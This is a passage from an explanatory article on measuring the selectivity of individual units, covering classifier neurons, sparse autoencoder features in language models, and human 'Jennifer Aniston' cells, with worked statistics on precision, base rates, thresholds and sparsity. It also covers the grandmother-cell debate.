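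Precision overstated the unit's selectivity because it took account of only 60 images. Class-conditional mean activity takes account of every image, but it can overstate selectivity for a different reason. A score of 0.9 means that the class's mean activation is 19 times the mean for all other images, and that second mean is usually tiny because most images don't activate a typical unit at all. The Monarch unit, for example, had an activation of zero on nearly 600,000 images. As a result, almost any class with a few strong responses gets a high score. In an appendix, Gale and colleagues construct a unit that responds to a single image from a class of 100 and to nothing else. It scores 1, the maximum, just as it would if it responded to all 100. One real unit scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws, although the most common category among its strongest activations was orangutans.

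The team also tested units in two other classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, that an earlier method, Network Dissection, had identified as bus detectors. Network Dissection compares the region of a picture where a unit is active with the region that shows the object, and counts the unit as a detector if the intersection over union (IoU) of the two regions is above 0.04. The table covers the unit with the highest IoU for buses in each of three networks, tested on 300 pictures of buses and 99,700 other pictures.

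| Network and training pictures | IoU | Buses that activate it | Other pictures that activate it | Buses in its top 100 | Class-conditional mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, objects | 0.11 | 99% | 82% | 0 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 100% | 91% | 27 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 99% | 49% | 53 | 0.82 |

All three units respond more strongly to buses on average, but none comes close to separating bus pictures from other pictures. The low pass mark is to blame more than IoU itself. At an IoU of 0.04, only one pixel in 25 of the area covered by the object or the unit's response is covered by both. The comparison also slightly understates the units' selectivity, because each photograph has only one category label, so a response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm.

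Another test used synthetic images that a program had adjusted to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Volunteers looked at panels of these images and said whether the images in each panel shared a recognisable object. At least 80 percent of the volunteers saw a shared object for 59 percent of output units, but for less than 5 percent of units in the two hidden layers tested.

### What defenders of these measures can say

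The best evidence that highly selective units represent concepts comes from a 2018 experiment in which Zhou and colleagues removed such units from a classifier. This tended to harm recognition of the corresponding category more than recognition of others. Gale and colleagues accept the result but think that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than elsewhere, and that losing this feature would make Monarchs harder to recognise.

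They also concede that the meaning of "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They suggest that one reasonable standard is a threshold at which hits outnumber both misses and false alarms. The Monarch unit does not meet this standard at either threshold in the table above.

Strong activations are worth studying because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so a large one has more effect. For this unit, the data justify saying that a very strong activation almost always means a Monarch. The label "Monarch detector" is too broad, because people tend to take it to mean that a Monarch almost always activates the unit strongly, which the data don't justify.

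Newer work has not settled which measure to use. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four measures of face selectivity to a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. One was an index that counts a unit as face-selective if it responds about twice as strongly to faces as to non-faces, and it selected up to 20 percent of units. The other three compared the responses statistically and selected at most 3 percent. Yet when the researchers used each measure to choose the same number of filters (groups of units that apply the same weights across the image), all four sets identified individual faces about equally well.

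### Two tests for the measures themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues looked for a way to compare measures without first agreeing on what a detector is. They reasoned that a good measure should give the right label a higher score than a label that is too narrow or too broad, and they turned this into two tests.

The *missing-labels test* checks for labels that are too narrow:

1. Take a neuron and the concept that describes it best, and mark every stimulus that contains the concept.
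2. Compute the measure's score.
3. Remove each mark with a probability of one half, as if the label had been "dog" instead of "pet".
4. Compute the score again, and record whether it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat for many neurons, and report the share for which the score fell.

The *extra-labels test* differs only in the third step, which adds marks to random stimuli until there are about twice as many marks. This imitates a label that is too broad.

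The team ran both tests on neurons from vision and language models in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The simulated neurons' concepts ranged from those present in half of all stimuli to those present in 1 in 10,000. A measure passed if its score fell more than 90 percent of the time in both tests, on both real and simulated neurons. Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU.

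Cosine similarity is correlation computed without subtracting each variable's mean. AUPRC is the area under a curve of precision against hit rate. The version of AUPRC that passed uses the label to predict the neuron's activity. The reverse version, which uses the neuron to detect the concept, passed on real neurons but failed in simulation when half the stimuli contained the concept.

The table gives the results on real neurons for the five that passed and six that did not, with the names used here.

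| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | 94% | 100% |
| Precision | 99% | 0% |
| Hit rate | 46% | 100% |
| AUC | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy (share of all stimuli classified correctly) | 24% | 70% |
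| Correlation on a sample of top and random stimuli | 88% | 60% |

Precision failed the extra-labels test on every neuron because its denominator, the number of stimuli that activate the unit, doesn't depend on the label. Broadening the label can only turn false alarms into hits, so precision stays the same or rises, even if the new label also covers thousands of stimuli that don't activate the unit. Any procedure that scores a label only on a unit's strongest responses has the same problem. If all 20 of a feature's top passages are about the Golden Gate Bridge, then all 20 are also about bridges, landmarks and California, so those passages can't show that these labels are too broad.

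Some researchers try to solve this by adding random stimuli. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 stimuli from the top 0.2 percent of activations and 25 random ones. This works for common concepts but not for rare ones. If a concept is present in 1 stimulus in 1,000, doubling the number of stimuli marked as containing it adds about one mark per 1,000 stimuli, so a random sample of 25 has only about a 2.5 percent chance of including an added mark. In the simulation at this frequency, the score fell in 2.7 percent of trials.

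Random marks are a crude model of a bad label, so the team repeated the tests on image classifiers with real narrower and broader categories from a dictionary of word meanings. The same five measures passed. The team then checked which measures gave the highest scores to correct labels on neurons with known functions, such as output neurons. Correlation came first, with an average of 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. Precision scored 0.67. But cosine similarity has a serious flaw. When the researchers added 1 to every activation in one model, which doesn't change what the neurons distinguish, the cosine similarity score dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the correlation score stayed the same.

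Passing the two tests shows only that a measure can detect two common mistakes, not that the measure is good. For example, a label is too narrow if it names only one meaning of a polysemantic neuron.

### Why rare concepts cause most of the failures

Most of the measures that failed did well when the concept was common. The simulated neurons show what goes wrong as it becomes rarer. Suppose that a neuron matches a concept perfectly and that the concept is present in a fraction γ of stimuli. If half the marks disappear, the remaining ones cover γ/2, and F1 is

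2(γ/2) / (γ + γ/2) = 2/3

whatever the value of γ. Doubling the marks also gives 2/3. Accuracy, by contrast, falls by only γ/2 when half the marks disappear. For a concept in 1 stimulus in 10,000, that is a drop of 0.00005, which is too small to notice. AUC has a similar problem. The stimuli that lost their marks become false alarms, but they are such a small part of the enormous number of stimuli without the concept that the false-alarm rate stays close to zero and AUC stays close to 1.

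Concepts in language are often as rare as 1 token in 10,000. Suppose a feature for such a concept has a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. In a million tokens, the feature is active on 90 of the 100 tokens where the concept is present and on 9,999 of the 999,900 where it is absent. Its precision is therefore 90 / 10,089, or 0.9 percent. The unit in the earlier calculation, whose concept was present in 1 percent of stimuli, had a precision of about 8 percent.

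The other measures describe this feature in very different ways:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.99 |
| AUC | about 0.995 |
| Correlation | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.018 |
| IoU | 0.009 |

The AUC calculation treats activations with and without the concept as two bell curves of equal width. If the feature were either on or off, the AUC would be 0.945. Accuracy is even less informative, since a feature that was never active would score 0.9999.

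The feature's hit rate is 90 times its false-alarm rate, so an activation multiplies the odds that the concept is present by 90, from 1:9,999 to about 1:111. This would help to narrow a search, but anyone who took each activation as a sign of the concept would nearly always be wrong.

The composition of the test set can hide this. On a set of 1,000 passages with the concept and 1,000 without, the same feature would be active on 900 of the first group and 10 of the second, for a precision of 99 percent. Such a set works well for estimating the hit rate and false-alarm rate, because it contains plenty of examples of both kinds. Precision on ordinary text then has to be calculated from those two rates and the concept's frequency in that text. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the frequency, precision is *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

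### Looking beyond the strongest responses

Researchers keep scoring only the strongest responses largely because measuring precision requires someone to judge just a few dozen stimuli, whereas measuring correlation over a whole dataset requires a judgement on every one. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reduced the cost of measuring correlation by *importance sampling*. They had people judge more of the images that were likely to affect the correlation, chiefly those that activated the neuron strongly and seemed, according to a model, to contain the concept. To correct the resulting bias, they weighted the images so that one with 50 times the usual chance of selection counts one-fiftieth as much. Together with a better way of combining several people's answers, this cut the estimated cost of a study of 1,000 neuron–label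 pairs from $108,000 to $720.

Human error is harder to remove. The paid raters were wrong about 13 percent of the time, even on simple concepts such as "lizard". If 100 of 10,000 images contained a concept, they would correctly mark 87 of those images but wrongly mark 1,287 others, which would make even a perfect label seem inaccurate. The team therefore combined the raters' answers with a prior estimate of how likely each image was to contain the concept.

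The researchers used the method to compare five ways of generating labels for neurons in two image classifiers. The best averaged a correlation of 0.19, so its labels accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in activation, and three of the others averaged about 0.12. Rater error probably lowered these figures. The researchers also attribute the low correlations to methods that look only at a neuron's strongest activations and produce labels too specific to describe the weaker ones. They suggest that the strongest activations may be a better guide to sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have fewer meanings than neurons do.

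Hit rates give that suggestion some support, with exceptions. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They call this hit rate "sensitivity", a term Pohl and colleagues use for a different measure. Most features of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, scored well. But of 1,347 features that an automatic test had rated highly interpretable, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth.

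The low hit rates seem to be real, not a result of the new passages being bad imitations. People compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature with its original examples, without knowing which were which. They judged 79 percent of them indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for passages that did activate the feature. The hit rates may even overstate how reliable features are as a whole, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four-fifths of their sample, including features that were rarely active and those that stopped responding when a passage was shortened. Larger sparse autoencoders, which learn more features, also had lower hit rates on average.

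### What to report and where to set the threshold

No single number is enough, so a useful report gives the hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision at a stated threshold, along with how often the concept occurs in the data. Readers can then work out the precision where the concept is rarer or more common. The number of stimuli that contain the concept also matters, since a hit rate of 100 percent means little if there were only three. Correlation over a representative sample also helps because it needs no threshold and can reveal that a label is too narrow or too broad. AUC is useful for comparing units on the same concept, but it should be reported with the precision.

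The threshold can matter as much as the measure. Suppose again that the feature's activations in the base-rate example follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows three thresholds, measured in standard deviations above the feature's mean activation when the concept is absent.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True and false activations per million tokens | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
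| 1.8 (greatest informedness) | 96% | 3.6% | 96 and about 35,600 | 0.3% | 0.005 |
| 2.3 (the original example) | 90% | 1% | 90 and 9,999 | 0.9% | 0.018 |
| 4.0 (greatest F1) | 35% | 0.003% | 35 and 32 | 52% | 0.42 |

AUC is 0.995 in every row. Maximising informedness ignores how rare the concept is and gives a threshold that is far too low for most purposes. Maximising F1 takes rarity into account, but here the feature misses about two-thirds of the cases. Which is better depends on what the label is supposed to mean. If it means that an activation indicates the concept, the threshold should be high enough for good precision, and researchers should report the low hit rate. Claiming that the feature catches nearly every instance requires a low threshold, and researchers should then report the number of false alarms.

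However researchers choose the threshold, they should use one set of stimuli to choose it and another to measure the rates they report. Trying many thresholds on the same data and keeping the best one partly fits noise, especially when only a few stimuli contain the concept. The right label for a unit can also depend on the threshold, so it is worth reporting the rates at two or three thresholds fixed in advance.

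## Estimating responses to stimuli that were never shown

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe how a unit responded to the stimuli in a test. Calling a cell a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also implies that it would stay quiet for thousands of people and things the patient never saw in the test. No experiment can check them all, so researchers have to estimate the missing responses from the ones they recorded.

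### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from eight epilepsy patients in 21 sessions, with electrodes in the hippocampus and neighbouring parts of the temporal lobe. In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers picked out the people and things that had activated at least one unit, and tried to return within a few hours with three to eight different pictures of each. Each testing session used about 89 pictures, with several views of about 14 people and objects and single pictures of unrelated things.

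The team counted a unit's spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after a picture appeared and took the median over the picture's six showings. The unit counted as responding if this median was at least two spikes and exceeded the unit's average before the pictures by more than five standard deviations. By this standard, 132 of the 993 units responded to at least one picture, and these units responded to 2.8 percent of the pictures on average. About two-thirds of the 993 were "multi-units", in which the software could not separate the spikes of several neighbouring cells.

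The famous unit was a single cell in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures in the testing session. The cell responded to all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston alone and to none of the other 80, which included pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt. It rarely fired between pictures, averaging 0.02 spikes in the 0.7 seconds before a picture appeared, but a picture of Aniston alone produced nearly five spikes in 0.3 seconds.

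To test whether a unit responded to a person and not just to particular photographs, the researchers computed the area under the ROC curve, treating that person's pictures as the ones that should activate it. They did the same for 99 random sets of the same number of pictures, and called the unit invariant if the area for the real set was larger than all 99. The area for the Aniston cell was 1, the maximum. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, with a median area of 0.94. Of these, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food.

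In 18 of the 21 sessions, the patients also saw written names. Eight of the 132 units responded both to pictures of a particular person or thing and to the matching name, but to no other name. One of these units responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and the words "Halle Berry", but not to other pictures of Catwoman.

Despite these results, the researchers gave three reasons for not claiming that each cell represents one concept. One was that some units, including eight of the 51 invariant ones, responded to more than one person or object. In the paper's supplement, *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, Quian Quiroga describes several such units. A second Aniston cell also responded to a similar-looking actress from Aniston's television series, *Friends*, and a unit that preferred the Tower of Pisa also responded to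 the Eiffel Tower. Another unit, recorded in the same session as the famous Aniston cell, responded to Aniston with Pitt but not to Aniston alone.

The researchers also pointed out that a short session covers very little of what a patient would recognise. Their remaining reason was that they had found effective pictures so easily. Suppose that a patient recognises 10,000 things and that each cell responds to exactly one of them. A session with 47 units and 94 random pictures would then produce an average of 0.44 responsive units (47 × 94 / 10,000). The team found about six per session. The comparison is rough because the six come from testing sessions, which reused pictures that had already worked. But a later set of screening sessions, with about 97 pictures each, had a similar proportion of responsive units. Either the cells respond to many more things than one, or the researchers were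 very good at guessing which picture each cell would respond to.

### What no response to 80 pictures allows

Let *p* be the share of all the things a patient recognises that would activate a cell. If a researcher picks *n* of those things at random, the chance that none of them activates it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest *p* that remains reasonably compatible with silence:

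*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For *n* = 80 it gives 3.75 percent. Out of 10,000 familiar things, the cell could respond to about 375 besides Aniston and still have about a one in twenty chance of responding to none of 80 random pictures. The figure of 375 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero.

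Showing that nothing else activates the cell would require much larger samples. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen things activated it, the upper bound would still be 30 in 10,000. If only one of the 10,000 did, a researcher would have to show 9,500 of them to be 95 percent sure of finding it. At 94 pictures per half-hour session, that would take about 100 sessions with the same cell, but the electrodes stay in for only seven to ten days and the recording conditions can change within hours.

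The rule assumes random sampling, but these pictures were not chosen at random. They also showed fewer than 80 different things, because testing sessions include several pictures of the same person or object. If they showed 30 different things, the bound would be about 10 percent. The researchers also favoured famous faces and things that mattered to the patient, so the true share among less familiar things may be lower than the recordings suggest. The calculation provides no bound for things that had no chance of being selected, such as a tune or a smell.

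A random sample helps to estimate how often a cell responds overall, but it can miss particular exceptions to the cell's label. If an Aniston cell also responds to five of her co-stars, but to nothing else, and each co-star appears in one of 10,000 pictures, a random sample of 80 has about a 4 percent chance of including any of those five pictures. Choosing six pictures of the cast of *Friends* would be a better way to find out where the label fails.

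### Estimating sparsity from many cells at once

The *sparsity* of a unit is the fraction of all stimuli that activate it, so a lower value means a sparser unit. If there are *U* distinct things to recognise, a grandmother cell has a sparsity of 1/*U*. At the other extreme, each unit in a fully distributed code responds to half of them.

In 2006 Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated sparsity with Bayes' rule. They began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *s* responses to *S* stimuli, the probability of a sparsity *a* is then proportional to

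*aˢ* (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *s*)

If a cell responds to one of 100 pictures, the most probable value for its sparsity, the fraction of stimuli it responds to, is 1 percent. But the average over all possible values, weighted by probability, is about 2 percent, which means the cell would respond to about 200 things in 10,000. For a cell that responds to none of the pictures, the average is about 1 percent, because 100 pictures are too few to distinguish a sparsity of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent.

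Many cells together provide more evidence. If none of a thousand cells responds to any of a hundred pictures, it is very unlikely that they all have a sparsity near 1 percent. To combine evidence across cells, the team assumed that all cells share one sparsity and respond independently of one another. They then used the number of units that responded in a session, and the number of pictures those units responded to, to calculate how likely each sparsity value was. They averaged the results over 34 sessions, which included 1,425 units from 11 patients.

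| Response threshold above baseline | Mean estimate of sparsity | Sparsity is below this with 95 percent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.54% | 1.4% |

Waydo and colleagues concluded that sparsity probably lies between 0.2 and 1 percent. They combined the estimate of 0.54 percent with two figures from other sources: about a billion neurons in this part of the brain, and between 10,000 and 30,000 objects that an adult can recognise. With these figures, a typical picture would activate about five million neurons, and each neuron would respond to between 50 and 150 objects.

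These figures depend on assumptions that the recordings could not test. The electrodes may miss most of the nearby cells, because they cannot detect a cell that never fires. In one part of the rat hippocampus, a bundle of four wires has 120 to 140 neurons within range, but researchers typically identify between one and five units on an electrode. Counting silent cells or using less familiar pictures would lower the estimate, so the team described its result as an upper bound. However, some of the unresponsive cells may have nothing to do with recognising objects. When the team left out half of the unresponsive cells, the estimate rose to 0.9 percent.

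They also considered that the cells might signal how recently the patient had seen something. Such a cell might respond to one or a few of the perhaps hundreds of things the memory system was tracking. The sparsity would be about the same, but the figure of 50 to 150 things per cell would not apply.

The model only partly matched the recordings. With a sparsity of 0.54 percent, 42 units and 88 pictures, it predicts that 15.9 units in a session will respond to at least one picture, but the recordings averaged 7.9. Together, those units responded to 16.4 different pictures, close to the predicted 17.9. Waydo and colleagues judged that the model agreed very well with the data, mainly because 4.1 percent of pictures activated two or more units, compared with a prediction of 2.2 percent. The shortfall in responsive units deserved more attention. Each responsive unit must have responded to at least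 two pictures on average, while the model predicts 1.3. This would be expected if a few cells respond fairly often and the rest hardly ever do.

### Two populations of cells

Two physicists, Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested this possibility directly. (MTL stands for medial temporal lobe.) They used counts that Mormann and colleagues had published in 2008, from screening sessions with an average of 97 pictures. Of 1,194 units in the hippocampus, 175 responded to at least one picture. If a cell has sparsity *a*, the probability that it responds to exactly *k* of *S* random pictures follows the binomial distribution:

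*P(k)* = [*S*! / (*k*! (*S* − *k*)!)] *aᵏ* (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *k*)

Magyar and Collins fitted three models to the counts. In the simplest, every cell has the same sparsity. In another, some cells share a sparsity and the rest never respond. The most flexible has two groups of cells that both respond, each with its own sparsity. The table compares the recorded counts with those the formula gives for each model's best fit, using rounded values.

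| Pictures that activated the unit | Units recorded | All units at 0.26% | 21% of units at 1.3%, the rest silent | 7% of units at 2.6%, 93% at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,019 | 925 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| 1 | 113 | 236 | 90 | 115 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 57 | 26 |
| 3 | 17 | 2 | 24 | 18 |
| 4 or more | 15 | 0.2 | 10 | 21 |

If all units shared one sparsity, more than twice as many would respond to exactly one picture as were observed, and almost none would respond to four or more. Adding silent cells to the model improves the fit, but it then predicts too many units that respond to two pictures and too few that respond to one. The model with two active groups comes close to the observed counts throughout.

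Magyar and Collins measured each model's misfit by squaring each gap between the recorded and predicted counts, dividing by the predicted count, and adding up the results for units that responded to between one and five pictures. A correct model should score about 2 to 4, depending on how many values it fits. The three models scored 510, 20 and 2.3. A model with two active groups also fitted data from the entorhinal cortex, the main source of input to the hippocampus, well. The fit was worse for the amygdala and poor for the parahippocampal cortex, so the result does not hold for the whole region.

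The two groups differ enough to bias any description based on the cells that respond. Take 1,000 hippocampal cells and 100 random pictures:

- Of the 70 cells with a sparsity of 2.6 percent, 93 percent respond to at least one picture (1 − 0.974¹⁰⁰), which makes 65 cells.
- Of the 930 cells with a sparsity of 0.1 percent, 9.5 percent respond to at least one picture (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), which makes about 89 cells.

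About 15 percent of the cells respond at all. Cells that respond frequently make up 7 percent of all cells but 42 percent of those a researcher would notice.

The model also gives a better estimate for a cell that responds to exactly one picture out of 100. About 84 such cells would come from the group that responds to 0.1 percent of things, and 13 from the group that responds to 2.6 percent. The cell therefore has an 86 percent chance of responding to about ten of 10,000 things and a 14 percent chance of responding to about 260. The average is about 44, far below the estimate of about 200 based on the cell's own record. In either case the cell should respond to several other things, but we can't tell which from the hundred pictures.

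Magyar and Collins suggest that the two groups may reflect the choice of pictures rather than two types of cell. If the researchers had played tunes instead, some of the rarely active cells might have responded often and some of the frequently active ones might have rarely responded. The fit also can't distinguish a larger group whose cells all have a sparsity of 0.1 percent from one whose sparsities average 0.1 percent, so a few cells in that group could respond to a single thing and others to dozens.

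### From sparsity to the number of concepts per cell

Going from a cell's sparsity to the number of concepts it represents takes a further step, because one picture may bring several concepts to mind. Magyar and Collins write the relation as

sparsity = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

They think a person remembers far more than 30,000 concepts if individual episodes count, and they use a million as an illustration. They also correct for multi-units by assuming that about a third of the units were single cells and the rest were pairs, which lowers the sparsity of the larger group to about 0.06 percent. With a million concepts, the number of concepts each cell represents multiplied by the number active at once is then 600. Each cell might represent 600 concepts, with one active at a time, or one concept, with a picture activating 600 at once. The numbers might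 also be 20 and 30. Counting responses can't distinguish these cases.

A cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, one of her co-stars. Magyar and Collins point out that a cell could respond to Aniston because it is part of the memory of a particular show. The label "Aniston" would then be wrong even if the cell represented only one concept.

Silent cells make a large difference here as well. If there are ten times as many cells as the electrodes detect, and the extra cells are all in the rarely active group, that group's sparsity is ten times lower. Collins and Jin's earlier analysis of the 2005 recordings, *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, allowed for up to 30 times as many cells as the recordings had found. They concluded that the rarely active cells could distinguish 100,000 categories or more, enough for them to be grandmother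 cells. They added that a theory of grandmother cells predicts two populations anyway, since highly selective cells need input from cells that respond to common features. Magyar and Collins, however, found that the measured sparsity is much too high for each cell to represent one concept if only one concept is active at a time.

Both conclusions follow from their assumptions. The disagreement is largely about cells that nobody has recorded, which may respond to the right stimulus or may do something else.

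### A measure that gives much higher values

Some researchers report sparsity values of 30 or 40 percent for similar brain areas, which seems to contradict everything above. Most of the difference comes from the definition. Treves and Rolls use the cell's firing rate *r* for each of *S* stimuli and don't set a threshold:

*a* = (Σ *r* / *S*)² / (Σ *r*² / *S*)

If a cell fires at one fixed rate for some stimuli and not at all for the others, the Treves–Rolls measure gives the fraction of stimuli that activate it, just as a threshold would. Real cells usually have some background activity. Suppose a cell fires 20 spikes per second for one picture out of 100 and is silent for the rest. The Treves–Rolls measure and a threshold of ten spikes per second both give 1 percent. If the cell instead fires once per second for each of the other 99 pictures, the threshold still gives 1 percent, but the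 Treves–Rolls measure rises to 28 percent. With two spikes per second for those pictures, it rises to 60 percent.

Rolls, in *Cortical coding*, reports an average of 0.34 for cells in the macaque hippocampus that respond when the monkey looks at a particular place. For 14 cells in the temporal visual cortex, tested on 68 pictures, the average was 0.65, and it fell to 0.33 after subtracting each cell's background rate. Background activity therefore explains only part of the difference. The temporal cells fired at high rates for a few pictures and at progressively lower rates for increasing numbers of others. Rolls argues that the lower rates matter because they also carry information about what the monkey saw. One face cell carried about 2 bits of information about each of the two faces it responded to most strongly, and smaller amounts about most of the other 18.

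Rolls found no cell in these studies with a sparsity of 1/68, or about 0.015, the value expected of a grandmother cell. But the calculation included only cells that responded to some of the pictures, and at least ten times as many responded to none. Rolls accepts that the true sparsity must therefore be much lower than 0.33.

Magyar and Collins object that when strong responses are rare enough, the Treves–Rolls measure reflects only the variation among weak ones. It approaches 1 / (1 + *v*²), where *v* is the standard deviation of the weak responses divided by their mean. If *v* is 1.4, the measure is about a third, however selective the cell's strong responses are. They acknowledge that a threshold suits cells that are usually quiet and occasionally very active, but not cells that fire steadily and vary their rate a little. A label like "Jennifer Aniston" describes strong responses, so the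 threshold measure is the relevant one for testing it. If a cell's weak responses also carry information, the label describes only part of what the cell does.

### The dispute over grandmother cells

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that neuroscientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. Bowers claimed that recordings of highly selective cells fit localist models better than they fit the distributed codes common in psychology. In a localist model, each familiar word, object or person has its own unit. Two replies appeared in 2010, and the three sides disagreed about what researchers could conclude from such recordings.

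In *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Bowers restates the theory that a cell represents one familiar category and responds most strongly to it. The cell may respond more weakly to similar things, and the brain identifies the category when the cell's activity passes a threshold. The theory concerns what a cell codes for, and a cell that codes for one thing can still respond to several. On this view, recordings of selective responses are evidence for the theory, and weak responses to other things are not evidence against it.

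Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, reply that Bowers never defined "codes for". They take the phrase to refer to where the brain stores knowledge, which they place in the connections between cells, and recordings of activity don't reveal what is stored there. They also argue that selective activity is not enough, because showing that a cell responds to only one thing would require testing it on everything. Researchers can at best estimate how sparsely it responds to the kind of stimuli tested. They cite a cell in a monkey's temporal lobe, the only one of 850 to respond strongly to just one of 27 faces. By the rule of three, it could still respond strongly to up to about a tenth of all faces.

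They also corrected a misreading of Waydo and colleagues, whose estimate that 50 to 150 things activate a cell counts distinct things. Bowers had suggested that these might all be pictures of one person. For a cell with a sparsity of at least 0.2 percent to respond to only one thing, there could be at most 500 things to recognise, which is far too few.

Plaut and McClelland's other objection is that "one thing" has no clear meaning. People see most of the objects they recognise, such as a particular piece of toast, only once. If there is a cell for toast in general, there could also be cells for different breads and different degrees of toasting, and wherever the division stops, some distinction that matters will be missing. Bowers answers that the theory covers only classes a person has learned to identify. If McClelland can't tell the tulip on his dining table from other tulips, he needs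 only one cell for all of them. Bowers makes the same point about a 2017 study in which Chang and Tsao looked for monkey cells selective for individual human faces and found none. The monkeys did not know the people, so the theory predicts no such cells. Bowers, Martin and Gale develop this criticism further in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

That answer addresses the objection about toast, but it makes any count of responses depend on what the individual can tell apart. In the 2005 study, one unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had called both buildings the Sydney Opera House, so the researchers treated them as one landmark. For a patient who could tell the buildings apart, the same responses would have counted as responses to two landmarks.

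In *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010) argued that grandmother-cell and distributed codes lie on one continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data. They wanted to measure how sparse a code is rather than classify it as one or the other. Different brain areas may also use different codes, with distributed ones in the early sensory areas and sparser ones higher up.

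Their proposal fits what recordings can show. Responses to a sample of pictures can give a range for a cell's sparsity, and they can refute the claim that a particular cell responds to only one thing. For example, the unit for the Tower of Pisa also responded to the Eiffel Tower. Bowers could reply that this was a weaker response to a similar thing, below the level at which the brain would identify the tower. But that reply requires a threshold fixed in advance, and the recordings don't show which threshold the rest of the brain uses. When Waydo and colleagues raised their threshold from three standard deviations to five, their estimate halved, and a higher threshold might lower it again.

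### Features that are active on very few texts

Researchers can run millions of passages through a language model and measure most features' sparsity directly, but they still have to estimate what happens on text outside the sample. The features that Templeton and colleagues called dead were inactive over 10 million tokens. By the rule of three, such a feature could be active on up to 3 tokens in 10 million, or 300,000 tokens in a trillion tokens of similar text. The real bound is looser, because neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and are not independent samples.

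Features collected from a small sample are biased in the same way as a collection of responsive brain cells. In 100,000 random tokens, a feature active on one token in 1,000 is virtually certain to appear, while one active on one in a million has less than a 10 percent chance. The features found and named this way will be broader than typical ones.

False alarms are the harder problem for rare concepts. Consider again a concept present in 1 passage in 10,000 and a feature with a hit rate of 90 percent. Even if the feature is inactive on all of 10,000 random passages without the concept, its false-alarm rate could still be 0.03 percent. At that rate, only 23 percent of its activations would come from passages with the concept. Supporting a precision of 90 percent in this way would take about 300,000 such passages without a false alarm.

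Sampling only from passages that activate the feature takes much less work. If a researcher picks 30 of these passages at random and all 30 contain the concept, the rule of three puts precision at 90 percent or more. The 20 passages with the strongest activations don't support such a bound because they aren't a random sample of activations.

These bounds apply only to text like the text sampled. A feature that is almost never active on web pages may be active all the time in computer code or customer conversations, just as a cell that does not respond to celebrities may respond to tunes. Anyone reporting a sparsity or precision figure should therefore describe the sampled text and give the number of passages, so that readers can judge how strong the evidence from an absence of exceptions is.

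## Choosing between rival descriptions of the same unit

Even a large random sample can leave several descriptions of a unit in contention. If most faces in the sample are round and most other things are not, a unit that responds to faces and one that responds to round things will have similar hit rates and false-alarm rates. More pictures of the same kind won't separate them, just as more ripe red apples could not separate ripeness from colour. A better procedure has three steps:

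1. Write down other descriptions that fit the responses so far.
2. Work out what each one predicts for new stimuli, and find stimuli on which the predictions disagree.
3. Show those stimuli and drop the descriptions that predict badly.

In *Face Neurons Encode More Than Just Faces*, Bardon imagines a "tennis neuron". If the neuron represents tennis, it should respond to a racket and a ball but not to a lemon. If it responds to small, round, yellow things, it should respond to the ball and the lemon but not to the racket. Showing the neuron the ball repeatedly can't help a researcher choose between these descriptions, because both predict a response.

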